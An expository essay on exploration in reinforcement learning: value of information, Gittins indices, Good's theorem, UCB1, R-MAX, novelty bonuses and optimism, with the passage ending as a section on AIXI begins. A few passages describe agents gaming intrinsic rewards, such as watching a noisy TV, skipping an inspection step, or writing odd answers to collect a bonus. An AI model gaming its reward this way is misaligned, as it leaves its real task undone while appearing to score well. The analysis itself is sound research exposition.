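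Uncertainty alone does not make information valuable. Suppose the doctor's estimate of 0.5 rested on a hundred cases, real or imaginary, half of them cures. Even three cures in a row would raise it only to about 0.515. With four patients, no result she could see in time would make her prefer the new treatment for the fourth, so the value of information is zero and she should not try the new treatment.

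The value of information also differs from the amount of information. In active inference, a theory of behaviour, agents choose actions by a score that adds expected *information gain*, the expected size of the change in their beliefs, to a measure of how well the results match their preferences. Wei shows that under certain assumptions the information-gain term makes up for part of what an open-loop planner loses, but warns that it can distract an agent from its task if it is weighted too heavily.

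For example, suppose the doctor has no results for the new treatment when she reaches her last patient. Trying it would produce an expected information gain of 0.19 (in units based on natural logarithms), the same as trying it on the first patient. Adding this gain at full weight to the expected reward raises the new treatment's score to 0.69, above the known treatment's 0.6. But the value of the information is zero because there are no later patients, so a Bayes-adaptive doctor uses the known treatment.

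Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, use a closer approximation to the value of exploring. They calculate how much an agent would gain from learning an action's exact value, average that gain over the agent's beliefs, and add the result to the action's estimated value as a bonus. An action gets a bonus only if learning about it could change the agent's choice. The bonus is still too high, as they note, because trying an action once rarely reveals its exact value.

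In the doctor's case, knowing the new treatment's exact success rate would raise the expected cure rate from 0.6 to 0.68, a gain of 0.08 for each later patient. Under a rule that credits one trial with this full gain, a trial on the first of three patients is worthwhile, because the gain of 0.16 across the two later patients exceeds the expected loss of 0.1 on the first. Backward induction shows that the trial is worthwhile only when there are at least four patients.

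### The Gittins index

The doctor had one unknown option. With many unknown options, the state has to include the agent's beliefs about all of them, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In 1979 the statistician John Gittins proved that a large class of bandit problems can be split into separate problems, one for each option.

Gittins values each arm by comparing it with a fixed payoff. Imagine that in every round the agent can either play an unknown arm or collect a payoff λ. It plays the arm only if λ is low enough. The *Gittins index* of the arm is the value of λ at which the agent is indifferent between playing the arm first and collecting the payoff first. Gittins proved that an agent maximises its expected discounted return if it always plays the arm with the highest index.

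The theorem requires that the arms be independent, that an arm stay as it is while the agent plays others, and that the agent discount by a constant factor over an unlimited future. (A discount factor of 0.9 fits a doctor who thinks that after each patient there is a 10% chance that no more will come.)

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the index as a ratio:

G = max over stopping rules τ of  E[ discounted reward before τ ] / E[ discounted number of rounds before τ ].

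A stopping rule determines when the agent gives up on the arm, based on the arm's payoffs so far. The index is thus the highest average payoff per discounted round that an agent can get from the arm if the agent can stop at any time.

Suppose each play of an arm wins or loses, the prior on its success rate is uniform, and the agent quits after the first loss. The probability that the first t plays all win is 1/(t + 1). The agent therefore makes play t + 1 with that probability, and wins it with an overall probability of 1/(t + 2). With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted wins are 1.73 and the expected discounted plays are 2.56, a ratio of 0.677, which is already far above the arm's prior mean of 0.5. Under the best stopping rule, the agent continues after some losses if they follow a good run, and the ratio equals the index, about 0.703. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first-loss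 rule gives a ratio of 0.793 and the index is about 0.870.

A doctor with a discount factor of 0.9 should try the untested treatment, which she expects to work half the time, even if the known one cures 70% of patients. With a discount factor of 0.99, she should try it even if the known one cures 86%. It is worth trying despite its much lower expected cure rate because she can stop if it turns out to be bad and keep using it if it turns out to be good.

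The gap of 0.203 between an index of 0.703 and a mean of 0.5 follows from the prior, the discount factor and the aim of maximising expected return. An agent could follow the same policy by adding 0.203 to its estimate as an exploration bonus, but nobody chose that number as a reward for trying new things.

### Why free information never lowers expected value

The value of information is never negative in the doctor's table. This is an instance of a general theorem, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967.

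Good was trying to explain why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence, given that one based on only a little can be just as correct relative to that evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that fact together with many others. Evidence-relative consequentialists need an explanation too. On their view an act can be right given very thin evidence, so they have to explain why anyone should look for more.

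Good's answer was that acting on more information has at least as high an expected value, provided the information costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose an agent must choose among acts j, with hypotheses i about the world, and u(i, j) is the value of act j if hypothesis i is true. Before choosing, it may run a free experiment that has exactly one of the results k. Let

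f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(i) · P(k | i) · u(i, j),

which is the part of act j's expected value that comes from cases where the result is k. An agent that chooses without looking must take one act for all results, so the best it can expect is the maximum over j of Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). For each result, the best act does at least as well as the act that the first agent chose. Adding up over the results,

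Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. An agent whose best act depends on the result therefore gains expected value by looking.

Janina Hosiasson, a logician and philosopher from Warsaw, published a version of the result in 1931, before Good's paper. In her setting, which Torsell describes as a series of bets on similar events, she showed that the bettor's total expected gain is at least as high with more information as with less. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note that he never published. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits Hosiasson with publishing first, and with the more general result that if one experiment always gives the agent at least as much information as another, its expected value is at least as high.

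The theorem isn't trivial, because true information can sometimes leave someone worse off, as an example from Pettigrew shows. Someone thinks that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an average of 7, so they would stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected value of 10, so they go out. If the day is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had without the information.

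Looking is still the better choice beforehand. It leads to an expected 10 in two cases out of three and 8 in the other, which averages 9.33, compared with 8 for not looking. The theorem, like evidence-relative consequentialism, concerns expectations, and it allows that a particular piece of evidence may mislead. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value. Some theories of rational choice that drop these assumptions can advise against free information.

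Good's theorem guarantees only that the value of the doctor's information is zero or more. That information is not free, because she gets it by treating someone, so the theorem does not show that she should try the new treatment. She still has to compare the information's value with the 0.1 she gives up, which she can do by backward induction.

### Cake or Death

Computer scientists have applied the same reasoning to agents that are unsure which outcomes are good. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) models an ethical agent as a planner in a partially observable Markov decision process, where the agent must infer a hidden part of the state from what it observes. The hidden part in this model is the right set of values, whereas in a Bayes-adaptive problem, another special case of such a process, it is how the world works.

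The simplest example, Cake or Death, comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that baking cakes for people is ethical and 50% to the hypothesis that killing people is. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if the first hypothesis is true, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if the second is true. A wrong guess is worth 0. Before choosing, the agent can also ask a companion, who always knows the right answer, without losing any value.

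- Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Killing at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- Asking, and then doing whatever the companion says is right, has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The agent asks. A greedy agent that considered only the two final acts would kill. As in the medical case, asking earns no reward itself but has the highest expected value because it leads to a better choice.

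### Armstrong's worry about learning one's goal

Armstrong used the example to show how an agent that learns its own goal can go wrong. As Abel and colleagues report his argument, the agent maximises a mixture of the goals it thinks possible, each weighted by the current probability that it is the true one. That mixture changes as the agent learns, and problems can arise in two ways.

The agent may judge the future by its present mixture. In Cake or Death, baking is worth 0.5 under that mixture and killing is worth 1.5. If the agent asks which is right, half the time it will hear that baking is right and will bake, which is worth less under its present mixture than killing. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so the agent kills without asking because that is worth 1.5.

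Having the agent judge actions by the mixture of goals it will hold later doesn't solve the problem if its predictions about the answer aren't tied to its beliefs about the goal. Suppose the agent is sure that the companion will say "cake" but still gives each goal a probability of 50%. Asking would leave it with a goal on which it can score at most 1, while staying ignorant lets it expect 1.5 from killing, so it has a reason not to ask.

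In reply, Abel and colleagues make the true goal a fixed, hidden fact about the world. Learning changes the agent's estimate of that fact but not the standard it is trying to meet, so the agent can't make its task easier by refusing to learn. Its predictions must also be consistent. If the companion always tells the truth and the agent is sure that the answer will be "cake", the agent must already be sure that baking is right. Good's theorem on free information then applies, so asking a free question can never have a lower expected value than not asking.

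The reply works for the agent they describe, but it moves the difficulty to the designer, who must specify in advance both the possible goals and how people's answers depend on the true one. This is easy in Cake or Death because the companion is never wrong. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this modelling is critical to building such an agent, and suggest that existing methods for learning from demonstrations, feedback and language could provide some of it.

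### The burning room

In their other example, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route is quick, but if there is a fire, the robot burns up with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but there is a 5% chance that the fire destroys the object before the robot reaches it. The robot doesn't know whether the person values the object or the robot more, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first and then choose its route based on the answer.

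These are their values for the case of a fire, with the figures for asking left undiscounted:

| Plan | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask first | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Whether the robot should ask depends on q, the probability that the person values the object more. Asking has an expected value of 5.2 + 0.8q, which exceeds the long route's 5.7 only if q is above 0.625, and the short route's 17.5q − 11 only if q is below about 0.97. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6 and the long route 5.7, so on these numbers the robot should take the long route without asking. Discounting makes asking less attractive, and with a discount factor of 0.95 it never beats the long route.

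So Abel and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow from their figures for every belief the robot might have. This seems to be partly because the figures are inconsistent. The short route is worth 10 if the object reaches safety, and losing the robot subtracts 20 if the person values it more and 5 if not. The −11 equals 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which is right if the object is lost whenever the robot is. But the 6.5 equals 10 − 0.7 × 5, which is right only if the object always reaches safety, even when the robot burns. The example's rules also deduct 10 for a destroyed object, but neither the −11 nor the long route's 5.7 includes this deduction, which would lower the long route's value to 5.2.

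Whether the robot should ask depends on how the example is repaired. If the object always gets out by the short route, that route is worth −4 or 6.5, depending on what the person prefers, and asking is best whenever q is between about 0.38 and 0.95. The robot should therefore ask at even odds, as Abel and colleagues say. If the object burns with the robot, the short route is worth −18 or −7.5. The long route is then better whatever the person prefers, so the answer could not change what the robot does, and the robot should not give up even 0.5 in value to get it.

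### Declining costly experiments

Abel and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind will not gather information when doing so would sacrifice too much value, so it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong.

This reassurance is limited, because weighing the value of information doesn't protect against a terrible act that the agent already thinks best. In Cake or Death, learning the answer raises the agent's expected value from 1.5 to 2, so the agent will give up at most 0.5 to learn it. If asking would lower its expected value by more than that, it kills three people without asking. Similarly, it will refuse the medical experiments only if its prior already gives enough weight to their being horrible.

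The agent will also give up more for information that can improve more later choices. With three patients, the doctor would not give up a tenth of a cure to learn about the new treatment. With 1,000 patients, the results of ten trials would raise the expected number of cures among the other 990 by about 69, so by the same calculation she should be willing to give up fifty cures to get those results.

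## The view that optimism is justified by its guarantees

Unlike a Bayes-adaptive doctor, an optimistic doctor doesn't need a prior or enough computing power to plan through every belief she might come to hold. She works out the highest success rate that the data still allow for each treatment and prescribes the one with the highest figure. If the treatment is as good as she supposed, her patients do well, and if it isn't, she finds this out and lowers her figure.

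This argument alone doesn't make optimism a good policy, because the agent might take too long to learn or lose too much reward while learning. For years researchers used optimism mainly because it worked. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, recall that it was listed under "Ad-Hoc Techniques" in a well-known survey and that Sutton and Barto called it a simple trick in their textbook. The case for optimism became much stronger once researchers could prove limits on how much an optimistic agent loses, whatever its environment is like.

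### The UCB1 rule

The best-known limit is for bandits. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study a rule they call UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The agent plays each arm once. From then on it plays whichever arm has the highest score

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has played that arm, and t is the number of plays of all arms so far. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

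The square root is the exploration bonus. After 100 plays in total, an arm the agent has played 10 times gets a bonus of 0.96, and one it has played 90 times gets 0.32. An arm's bonus shrinks when the agent plays it and rises slowly when the agent plays another arm, so the agent eventually returns to every arm.

The size of the bonus comes from an inequality about averages. The average of n independent rewards falls below the arm's true mean by a or more with probability at most e^(−2na²). If a is the UCB1 bonus after t total plays, this probability is at most t⁻⁴, which is one in 10,000 after ten plays. An arm's score is therefore very unlikely to be lower than its true mean.

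Now suppose the agent plays an inferior arm whose true mean is Δ below the best arm's. At least one of the following must be true:

- The best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The inferior arm's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The inferior arm's bonus is more than Δ/2.

Otherwise the best arm would have the higher score. The first two are so rare that, over the whole run, they account for only a handful of plays on average. The third stops being true once the agent has played the inferior arm 8 ln N / Δ² times, where N is the total number of rounds. Each play of the arm costs Δ, so adding up over the inferior arms gives the bound that Auer and colleagues prove:

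expected regret ≤ Σ [ 8 ln N / Δ + (1 + π²/3) · Δ ].

The important part is ln N. Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### How good the guarantee is

For the two arms from earlier, which win 70% and 40% of the time, the bound limits expected regret over 100,000 rounds to about 308, while always playing the worse arm would give an expected regret of 30,000. The bound is useless for runs shorter than about 570 rounds, because it is higher than the expected regret from always playing the worse arm. Over 100 rounds, for example, it allows an expected regret of 124, although the maximum possible is 30.

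No rule can improve on logarithmic growth if it has to do well everywhere. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985. Consider any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of N, whatever the arms' true means. In the long run it must play each inferior arm at least about

ln N / D

times, where D measures how easily the arm's results can be told apart from those of the best arm. (Formally, D is the relative entropy between the two reward distributions.) The condition about doing well everywhere is essential. A gambler who always plays the left-hand machine has no regret at all if that machine happens to be best.

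The lower bound exists because the gambler has to rule out the possibility that the arm that looks worse is really slightly better. Only playing that arm can provide the evidence, and a longer run requires more evidence because a mistake would lose more reward. For success rates of 0.4 and 0.7, D is 0.19, so the lower bound suggests about 60 plays of the worse arm over 100,000 rounds. The proof for UCB1 guarantees at most about 1,000. UCB1 therefore has the right rate of growth but possibly a much larger constant, and Auer and colleagues give a more complicated optimistic rule that closes most of the gap.

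However, a strategy can have a logarithmic bound without being optimistic. With a fixed ε, epsilon-greedy's regret grows in proportion to N, but Auer and colleagues prove that it grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t. For this, the agent must know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best, which UCB1 doesn't require.

The proofs also don't predict performance very well. On seven test problems of 100,000 plays each, the version of epsilon-greedy that explores less over time almost always did best when optimally tuned, but deteriorated quickly when tuned badly. Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for a variant of UCB1 that adjusts its bonus to the observed variance, but it usually came close to the optimally tuned epsilon-greedy and did far better than plain UCB1.

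### R-MAX

R-MAX, the algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, extends optimism to Markov decision processes by putting it into the agent's model of the world. The agent assumes that every action it has not yet tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward, R_max, for ever. It then repeats three steps:

1. It computes the best policy for this partly fictitious model and follows it for T steps.
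2. It records the reward and the next state each time it tries an unfamiliar action.
3. When it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fiction with the observed frequencies and plans again.

The agent always does what is best according to its model, and it explores without ever deciding to, because the model makes unfamiliar places attractive. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, over any T steps and for any margin α, either the agent's expected average reward is within α of the best achievable, or the agent has a probability of at least α/R_max of trying something unfamiliar.

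The proof makes the informal argument for optimism exact. The fictitious model's estimates are never too low, so the reward it predicts is at least as high as the agent could really get. The model is accurate in the parts of the environment the agent knows well (the full proof also allows for small errors there). Any shortfall between the real and predicted reward must therefore come from runs that reach unfamiliar parts, and each such run can account for at most R_max. So a large shortfall means that the agent often reaches unfamiliar parts, and there are only so many of them to learn about. With high probability, R-MAX gets close to the best achievable average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

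A polynomial bound can still be enormous. The proof for R-MAX requires the agent to try each action in each state about (4·S·T·R_max / ε)³ times before treating it as familiar, where S is the number of states and ε is the accepted loss. With five states, rewards between 0 and 1, T = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is eight billion times. In practice, users pick a far smaller number that works, so the theorem no longer applies to what they run.

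In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) compare their own optimistic algorithm with R-MAX. Their algorithm gives each action a single imaginary visit to a "Garden of Eden" and updates its model after every step, while R-MAX waits until it has enough data. In the SixArms problem, an agent chooses among six slot machines that lead to different payoff rooms, and the machines that lead to the best rooms rarely win. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, R-MAX earned an average of 2.8 million points, their algorithm earned 10.0 million, and an algorithm that adds a bonus based on visit counts earned 9.5 million.

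They also compared methods in a 50 × 50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and decoy rewards of 500 in two other corners. Epsilon-greedy learned a policy within 5% of the best in none of 20 runs with ε = 0.2, and in four of 20 with ε = 0.4. The new optimistic algorithm did so in all 20, after about 19,000 steps.

### Bonuses for novelty

A simpler method uses visit counts. The agent receives its ordinary reward plus β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s and β sets the strength of the bonus. Since the bonus is part of the reward, planning also includes it in the values of earlier states, so the agent will pass through states it has visited often to reach ones it has rarely visited.

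Counts are no use in a video game where almost every screen is new. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes *pseudo-counts*, which Marc Bellemare and his colleagues proposed for such cases. A program predicts how likely each screen is, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that probability rises after the program sees the screen again. If a screen has made up 3 of 10 observations, one more sighting raises its share from p = 3/10 to p′ = 4/11. The formula p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p) then recovers the count of 3. It also gives a usable number when the probabilities come from a neural network that keeps no counts, and seeing one screen can raise the pseudo-counts of similar screens.

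Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compute the bonus without counts. They take a neural network with random, fixed weights and train a second network to predict its output. The second network predicts well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so they use its error as the bonus. They tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Their agent beat the average human score and occasionally finished the first level. As far as they knew, it was the first method to beat that score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

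These bonuses have a weaker justification than UCB1's. The proofs for UCB1 and R-MAX assume exact counts, and the R-MAX proof also assumes that the agent can solve its model. A novelty bonus may also reward something other than useful learning. An agent rewarded for surprise can spend its time in front of a television showing static, which is called the noisy-TV problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes an agent that already understands a display's randomness perfectly and still earns reward by keeping the display on. In another of its examples, when the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises a count-based bonus skips an inspection step.

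Adding a bonus to the reward can also change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that an added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies this theorem to E3B and NovelD, two widely used bonuses that don't have this form. These bonuses reset in every episode, so they need not fade as training goes on, and an agent may keep seeking novelty when it should be finishing the task.

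Researchers still consider novelty bonuses useful where rewards are rare, but think they need care. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they give more consistent feedback but can lead to worse policies. Others have applied the idea to language models. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains a model on questions with checkable answers and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. An answer's 25th appearance earns a fifth of what its first did. The method trains only the reasoning that leads up to the answer, to stop the model from collecting the bonus simply by writing odd answers. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) also uses UCB1 as the theoretical basis for exploration in reasoning models, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025)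 tests optimistic bonuses when training models on preference judgements.

### Sixteen failures

The two-treatment example allows a direct comparison between UCB1 and expected value. The doctor knows that the old treatment cures 60% of patients, so it gets no bonus and always scores 0.6. One patient has already received the old treatment, which counts towards t. She then starts giving patients the new treatment, and none of them recover.

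| Failures in a row | UCB1 score of the new treatment | Posterior mean | Probability that it beats 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.177 | 0.333 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 0.143 | 1 in 244 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.083 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 15 | 0.608 | 0.059 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 16 | 0.595 | 0.056 | 1 in 5.8 million |

After k failures in a row, the new treatment's score is √(2 ln(k + 1) / k), which first falls below 0.6 at k = 16. Under UCB1 the doctor therefore switches to the old treatment only after 16 failures. Treating one patient with the old treatment raises t from 17 to 18 and the new treatment's score to 0.601, so she switches back to the new treatment for the next patient.

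An unbroken run of failures gives the new treatment its lowest possible score at each stage, so all 16 patients would have received it whatever the results. If she has only 16 patients to treat, she expects 8 cures on her prior, compared with 9.6 if she never experiments. With four patients she expects 2 cures, fewer than with Thompson sampling, the greedy rule or the Bayes-adaptive plan.

Supposing that one more trial would reveal the new treatment's exact cure rate gives a generous upper limit on how many failures a Bayes-adaptive doctor should tolerate. After k failures, that knowledge would add 0.4^(k+2) / (k+2) expected cures for each later patient, while the trial itself would lose 0.6 − 1/(k+2) expected cures. With 100 patients, a fourth trial after three failures would add at most 0.20 expected cures and lose 0.40, so the doctor gives up after three straight failures at the latest.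 For a sixteenth trial to be worthwhile after 15 failures, she would need more than 50 million later patients.

Defenders of UCB1 can answer that all these figures rest on the doctor's prior, which might be badly wrong, while the regret bound holds for every pair of cure rates. That is a real advantage, and it also limits the expected loss. If two treatments' cure rates differ by Δ, a doctor treating N patients can expect to lose at most NΔ cures by using the inferior one, and the regret bound also limits this loss to roughly 8 ln N / Δ. The smaller of these limits is at most √(8N ln N) for any Δ. Since this holds for every pair of cure rates, it also holds on average under any prior. A doctor who uses standard UCB1 on a million patients can therefore expect to lose at most about 10,500 cures compared with knowing the better treatment from the start, or about 0.01 per patient.

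So an expected-value maximiser with very many patients has little reason to object to UCB1 as a long-run policy. But a policy can be nearly the best over a million patients and still make some choices that plainly don't maximise expected value, such as the one on the sixteenth trial.

### The last round

When the doctor knows that the next patient is the last, further information has no value, so an expected-value maximiser with any prior prescribes the treatment with the higher posterior mean. After the new treatment has failed 15 times, that is the old treatment, at 0.6 against 0.059. Under UCB1 she prescribes the new one, which lowers the patient's expected chance of a cure by about 0.54 and brings no benefit in return.

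Perhaps UCB1 fits some other prior. A doctor might start out as confident in the new treatment as if she had already seen it cure 25 patients and fail one. After 15 more failures, she would still estimate its cure rate at 25/41, or 0.61, so it would make sense for her to prescribe it to a last patient. After one more failure, her estimate would fall to 25/42, just below 0.6, and she would switch to the old treatment, again as UCB1 does.

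The match ends when UCB1 returns to the new treatment after a single patient on the old one. That patient's result doesn't change her estimate for the new treatment, which is still 25/42, so if the next patient is the last, she should use the old treatment again. The same argument works for every prior. With the new treatment's record fixed at 16 failures, UCB1 gives the old treatment to a last patient who comes 18th and the new one to a last patient who comes 19th. No expected-value maximiser with a single prior would do both, except in a tie. UCB1 is therefore not a Bayes-adaptive agent with an unstated prior.

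The natural reply is that UCB1 was not designed to take the number of rounds as an input, so it would be unfair to fault it for ignoring that number. Auer and colleagues prove their bound for any number of plays so that the agent need not know when the run will end.

The reply is partly right, but ignorance of the horizon doesn't explain the sixteenth trial. A doctor who doesn't know how many patients are coming can still assign probabilities to the possible numbers and plan accordingly. On her prior, the trial makes sense only if she expects more than 50 million later patients.

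Including the horizon in the rule, for example by replacing ln t with ln N, helps only partly. The new treatment's score then changes only when the doctor uses it, so the odd return after one patient disappears. But the bonus still doesn't shrink as the end approaches, and with N = 100 the rule allows 26 failures instead of 16.

A second way is to replace ln t with ln m, where m is the number of patients still to treat. For the last patient m is 1, so the bonus is zero and the doctor compares the averages. But with two patients left and one failure so far, the new treatment scores √(2 ln 2), or 1.18, so she tries it again. Even a cure would raise her estimate only to 0.5, still below 0.6, so the result couldn't affect the last patient's treatment. The information therefore has no value with two patients left either, but the bonus is still positive.

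A bonus would have to equal the value of the information to avoid such cases altogether, and calculating that value is the very work that optimism is meant to save. (Whether optimism is a good approximation to Bayes-adaptive planning is a separate question.)

### Choosing by the best case

If optimism doesn't maximise expected value, it may follow a different standard. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimistic agent as one that has a set of hypotheses about its environment and no probabilities over them. For each policy it finds the hypothesis under which that policy has the highest expected return, and then it picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

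choose π to maximise  max over ν of V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π if hypothesis ν is true.

The agent is optimistic only about which hypothesis is true. Within each hypothesis, it still weighs outcomes by their probabilities rather than assuming that chance will favour it. UCB1 roughly fits this description if the hypotheses are the success rates within each arm's margin of error. So does R-MAX, whose hypotheses differ about the actions it has rarely tried.

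In decision theory, this is an extreme case of a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed for choices without probabilities. The rule scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, and the optimistic extreme puts all the weight on the best. A pessimist at the other extreme picks the act whose worst case is least bad. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised a version of this pessimistic rule in 1989, using a set of priors instead of a single one.

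In a one-off choice, the best-case rule can lead to terrible decisions. In the case of Jill and the three drugs, A and C are each worth 50 at best, while the safe drug B is worth 40. An optimist therefore gives A or C and has an even chance of killing the patient.

Sunehag and Hutter consider long sequences of choices. They compare an option whose return lies between 0.2 and 0.85 with one whose return lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If every value in each range is equally likely, the expected returns are 0.525 and 0.75, so an agent maximising expected value on a single choice would take the second. They argue that an agent may still rationally choose the first, because it might be the best option available. They contrast this with exploring for its own sake, which could lead an agent to try an option worth at most 0.3 just because it is uncertain. An optimist never tries such an option when another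 is sure to return at least 0.7.

Whether choosing the wider range is worthwhile depends on how many choices remain. Suppose one try reveals the first option's return, and the agent keeps that option only if its return exceeds 0.75. Compared with always taking the second option, this strategy loses 0.225 in the first round and gains less than 0.008 in each later one, so it does better only if there are at least 30 later rounds. The best-case rule selects the first option even if there are no later rounds.

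### Sunehag and Hutter's axioms

Sunehag and Hutter support their claim that optimism is rational with axioms about betting. An agent faces bets on an unknown outcome and must accept or reject each one. The two sets of axioms are:

| | Strict rationality | Rational optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent accepts or rejects every bet | The agent accepts or rejects every bet, never both |
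| The two sides of a bet | It accepts one side exactly when it rejects the other | It never rejects both sides, but may accept both |
| Combining bets | Any combination of acceptable bets is acceptable | Any combination of rejected bets is rejected |
| Sure outcomes | It accepts a sure profit | It rejects a sure loss |

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, shows that an agent that satisfies the strict axioms acts as if it had one set of probabilities and accepted the bets with positive expected value. An agent that satisfies the looser axioms acts as if it had several sets of probabilities and accepted any bet with positive expected value under at least one of them.

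Suppose such an optimist allows the chance of heads to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone offers a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the bet is worth 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, so the optimist accepts. By the same reasoning, it would accept a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1.2 on heads. But the two bets together lose 0.2 however the coin lands, so the optimist must reject them if they are offered as a package.

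An agent with a single set of probabilities can't fall into this pattern, which is one traditional reason for having a single set. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent doesn't accept several bets at once, so the combination need not arise. They add that in some settings the agent sees the outcome only if it accepts the bet. In those settings, an agent that turns down every doubtful bet never learns which ones were good.

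This is a good reason to accept some doubtful bets, but an expected-value maximiser that plans over the whole sequence has the same reason. Sunehag and Hutter accept this. They regard the strict axioms as right for an agent that can plan its entire life, and offer the looser ones for an agent that has to plan over a much shorter period than its designer cares about.

### How likely the best case is

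Sunehag and Hutter claim that an optimistic agent has the advantage of eventually doing well in whichever environment it is in. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such an agent eventually acts optimally in every environment of a finite deterministic class. The later paper also bounds the number of mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, each hypothesis the agent discards accounts for at most 46 steps on which its discounted future reward is more than 0.1 below the best achievable from that point.

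One of their examples shows how an expected-value maximiser can miss out on reward. The agent starts on the first of six squares in a row, where it earns 0 per step. The next four squares give −1 per step, and the last gives +1 per step on one hypothesis and −1 on the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the last square is good. If it is bad, the agent walks back, and the trip is worth about −6.1. At even odds the trip has an expected value of −1.5, so a maximiser stays on the first square and never learns which hypothesis is true, whereas an optimist walks to the end and finds out.

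*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) summarises this line of work as showing that maximising expected utility alone can be strictly worse than optimism. That is true if we judge the agent by how it does in the actual environment. If the last square is good, the maximiser never gets its reward. But relative to its own probabilities it made no mistake, even accounting for everything it could have learned, because the −1.5 already includes the freedom to stay at the far end or come home.

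Going has the higher expected value only if the good hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.66. The optimist goes whenever that hypothesis is on its list, whether its probability is 0.5 or one in a million. The main objection to the best-case rule is that it ignores this probability, and the guarantees don't remove the objection. They limit how many steps the agent can waste on hypotheses that turn out to be false, but they give no reason to think that the possible gain is worth those steps.

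Optimists can reply that their agents do drop hypotheses that fit the data badly. When environments involve chance, Sunehag and Hutter have the agent discard any hypothesis that makes its history much less likely than the best-fitting one does, and UCB1's margins of error have a similar effect. But likelihood then matters only as a cut-off, so a hypothesis just above it can decide what the agent does, while one just below it has no effect. UCB1's cut-off is also very low. After 15 failures, the doctor using it still prescribes as if the new treatment cured 60.8% of patients, although the chance of a treatment that good failing 15 times in a row is less than one in a million.

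## AIXI and whether a prior can stand in for evidence

A Bayes-adaptive doctor starts with a prior, so unlike an optimist she can weigh how likely the best case is. Her prior needed no defence in the two-treatment example, which stipulates that her evidence supports it, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings can't rely on a stipulation. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a single prior for all the problems that a computer program could generate, and defined an agent, AIXI, that maximises expected return under that prior.

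If Hutter's prior captures what the evidence supports, AIXI is evidence-relative consequentialism in mathematical form, at least where reward measures the good. If the prior doesn't capture this, AIXI only works out the consequences of one set of starting beliefs.

### Defining AIXI

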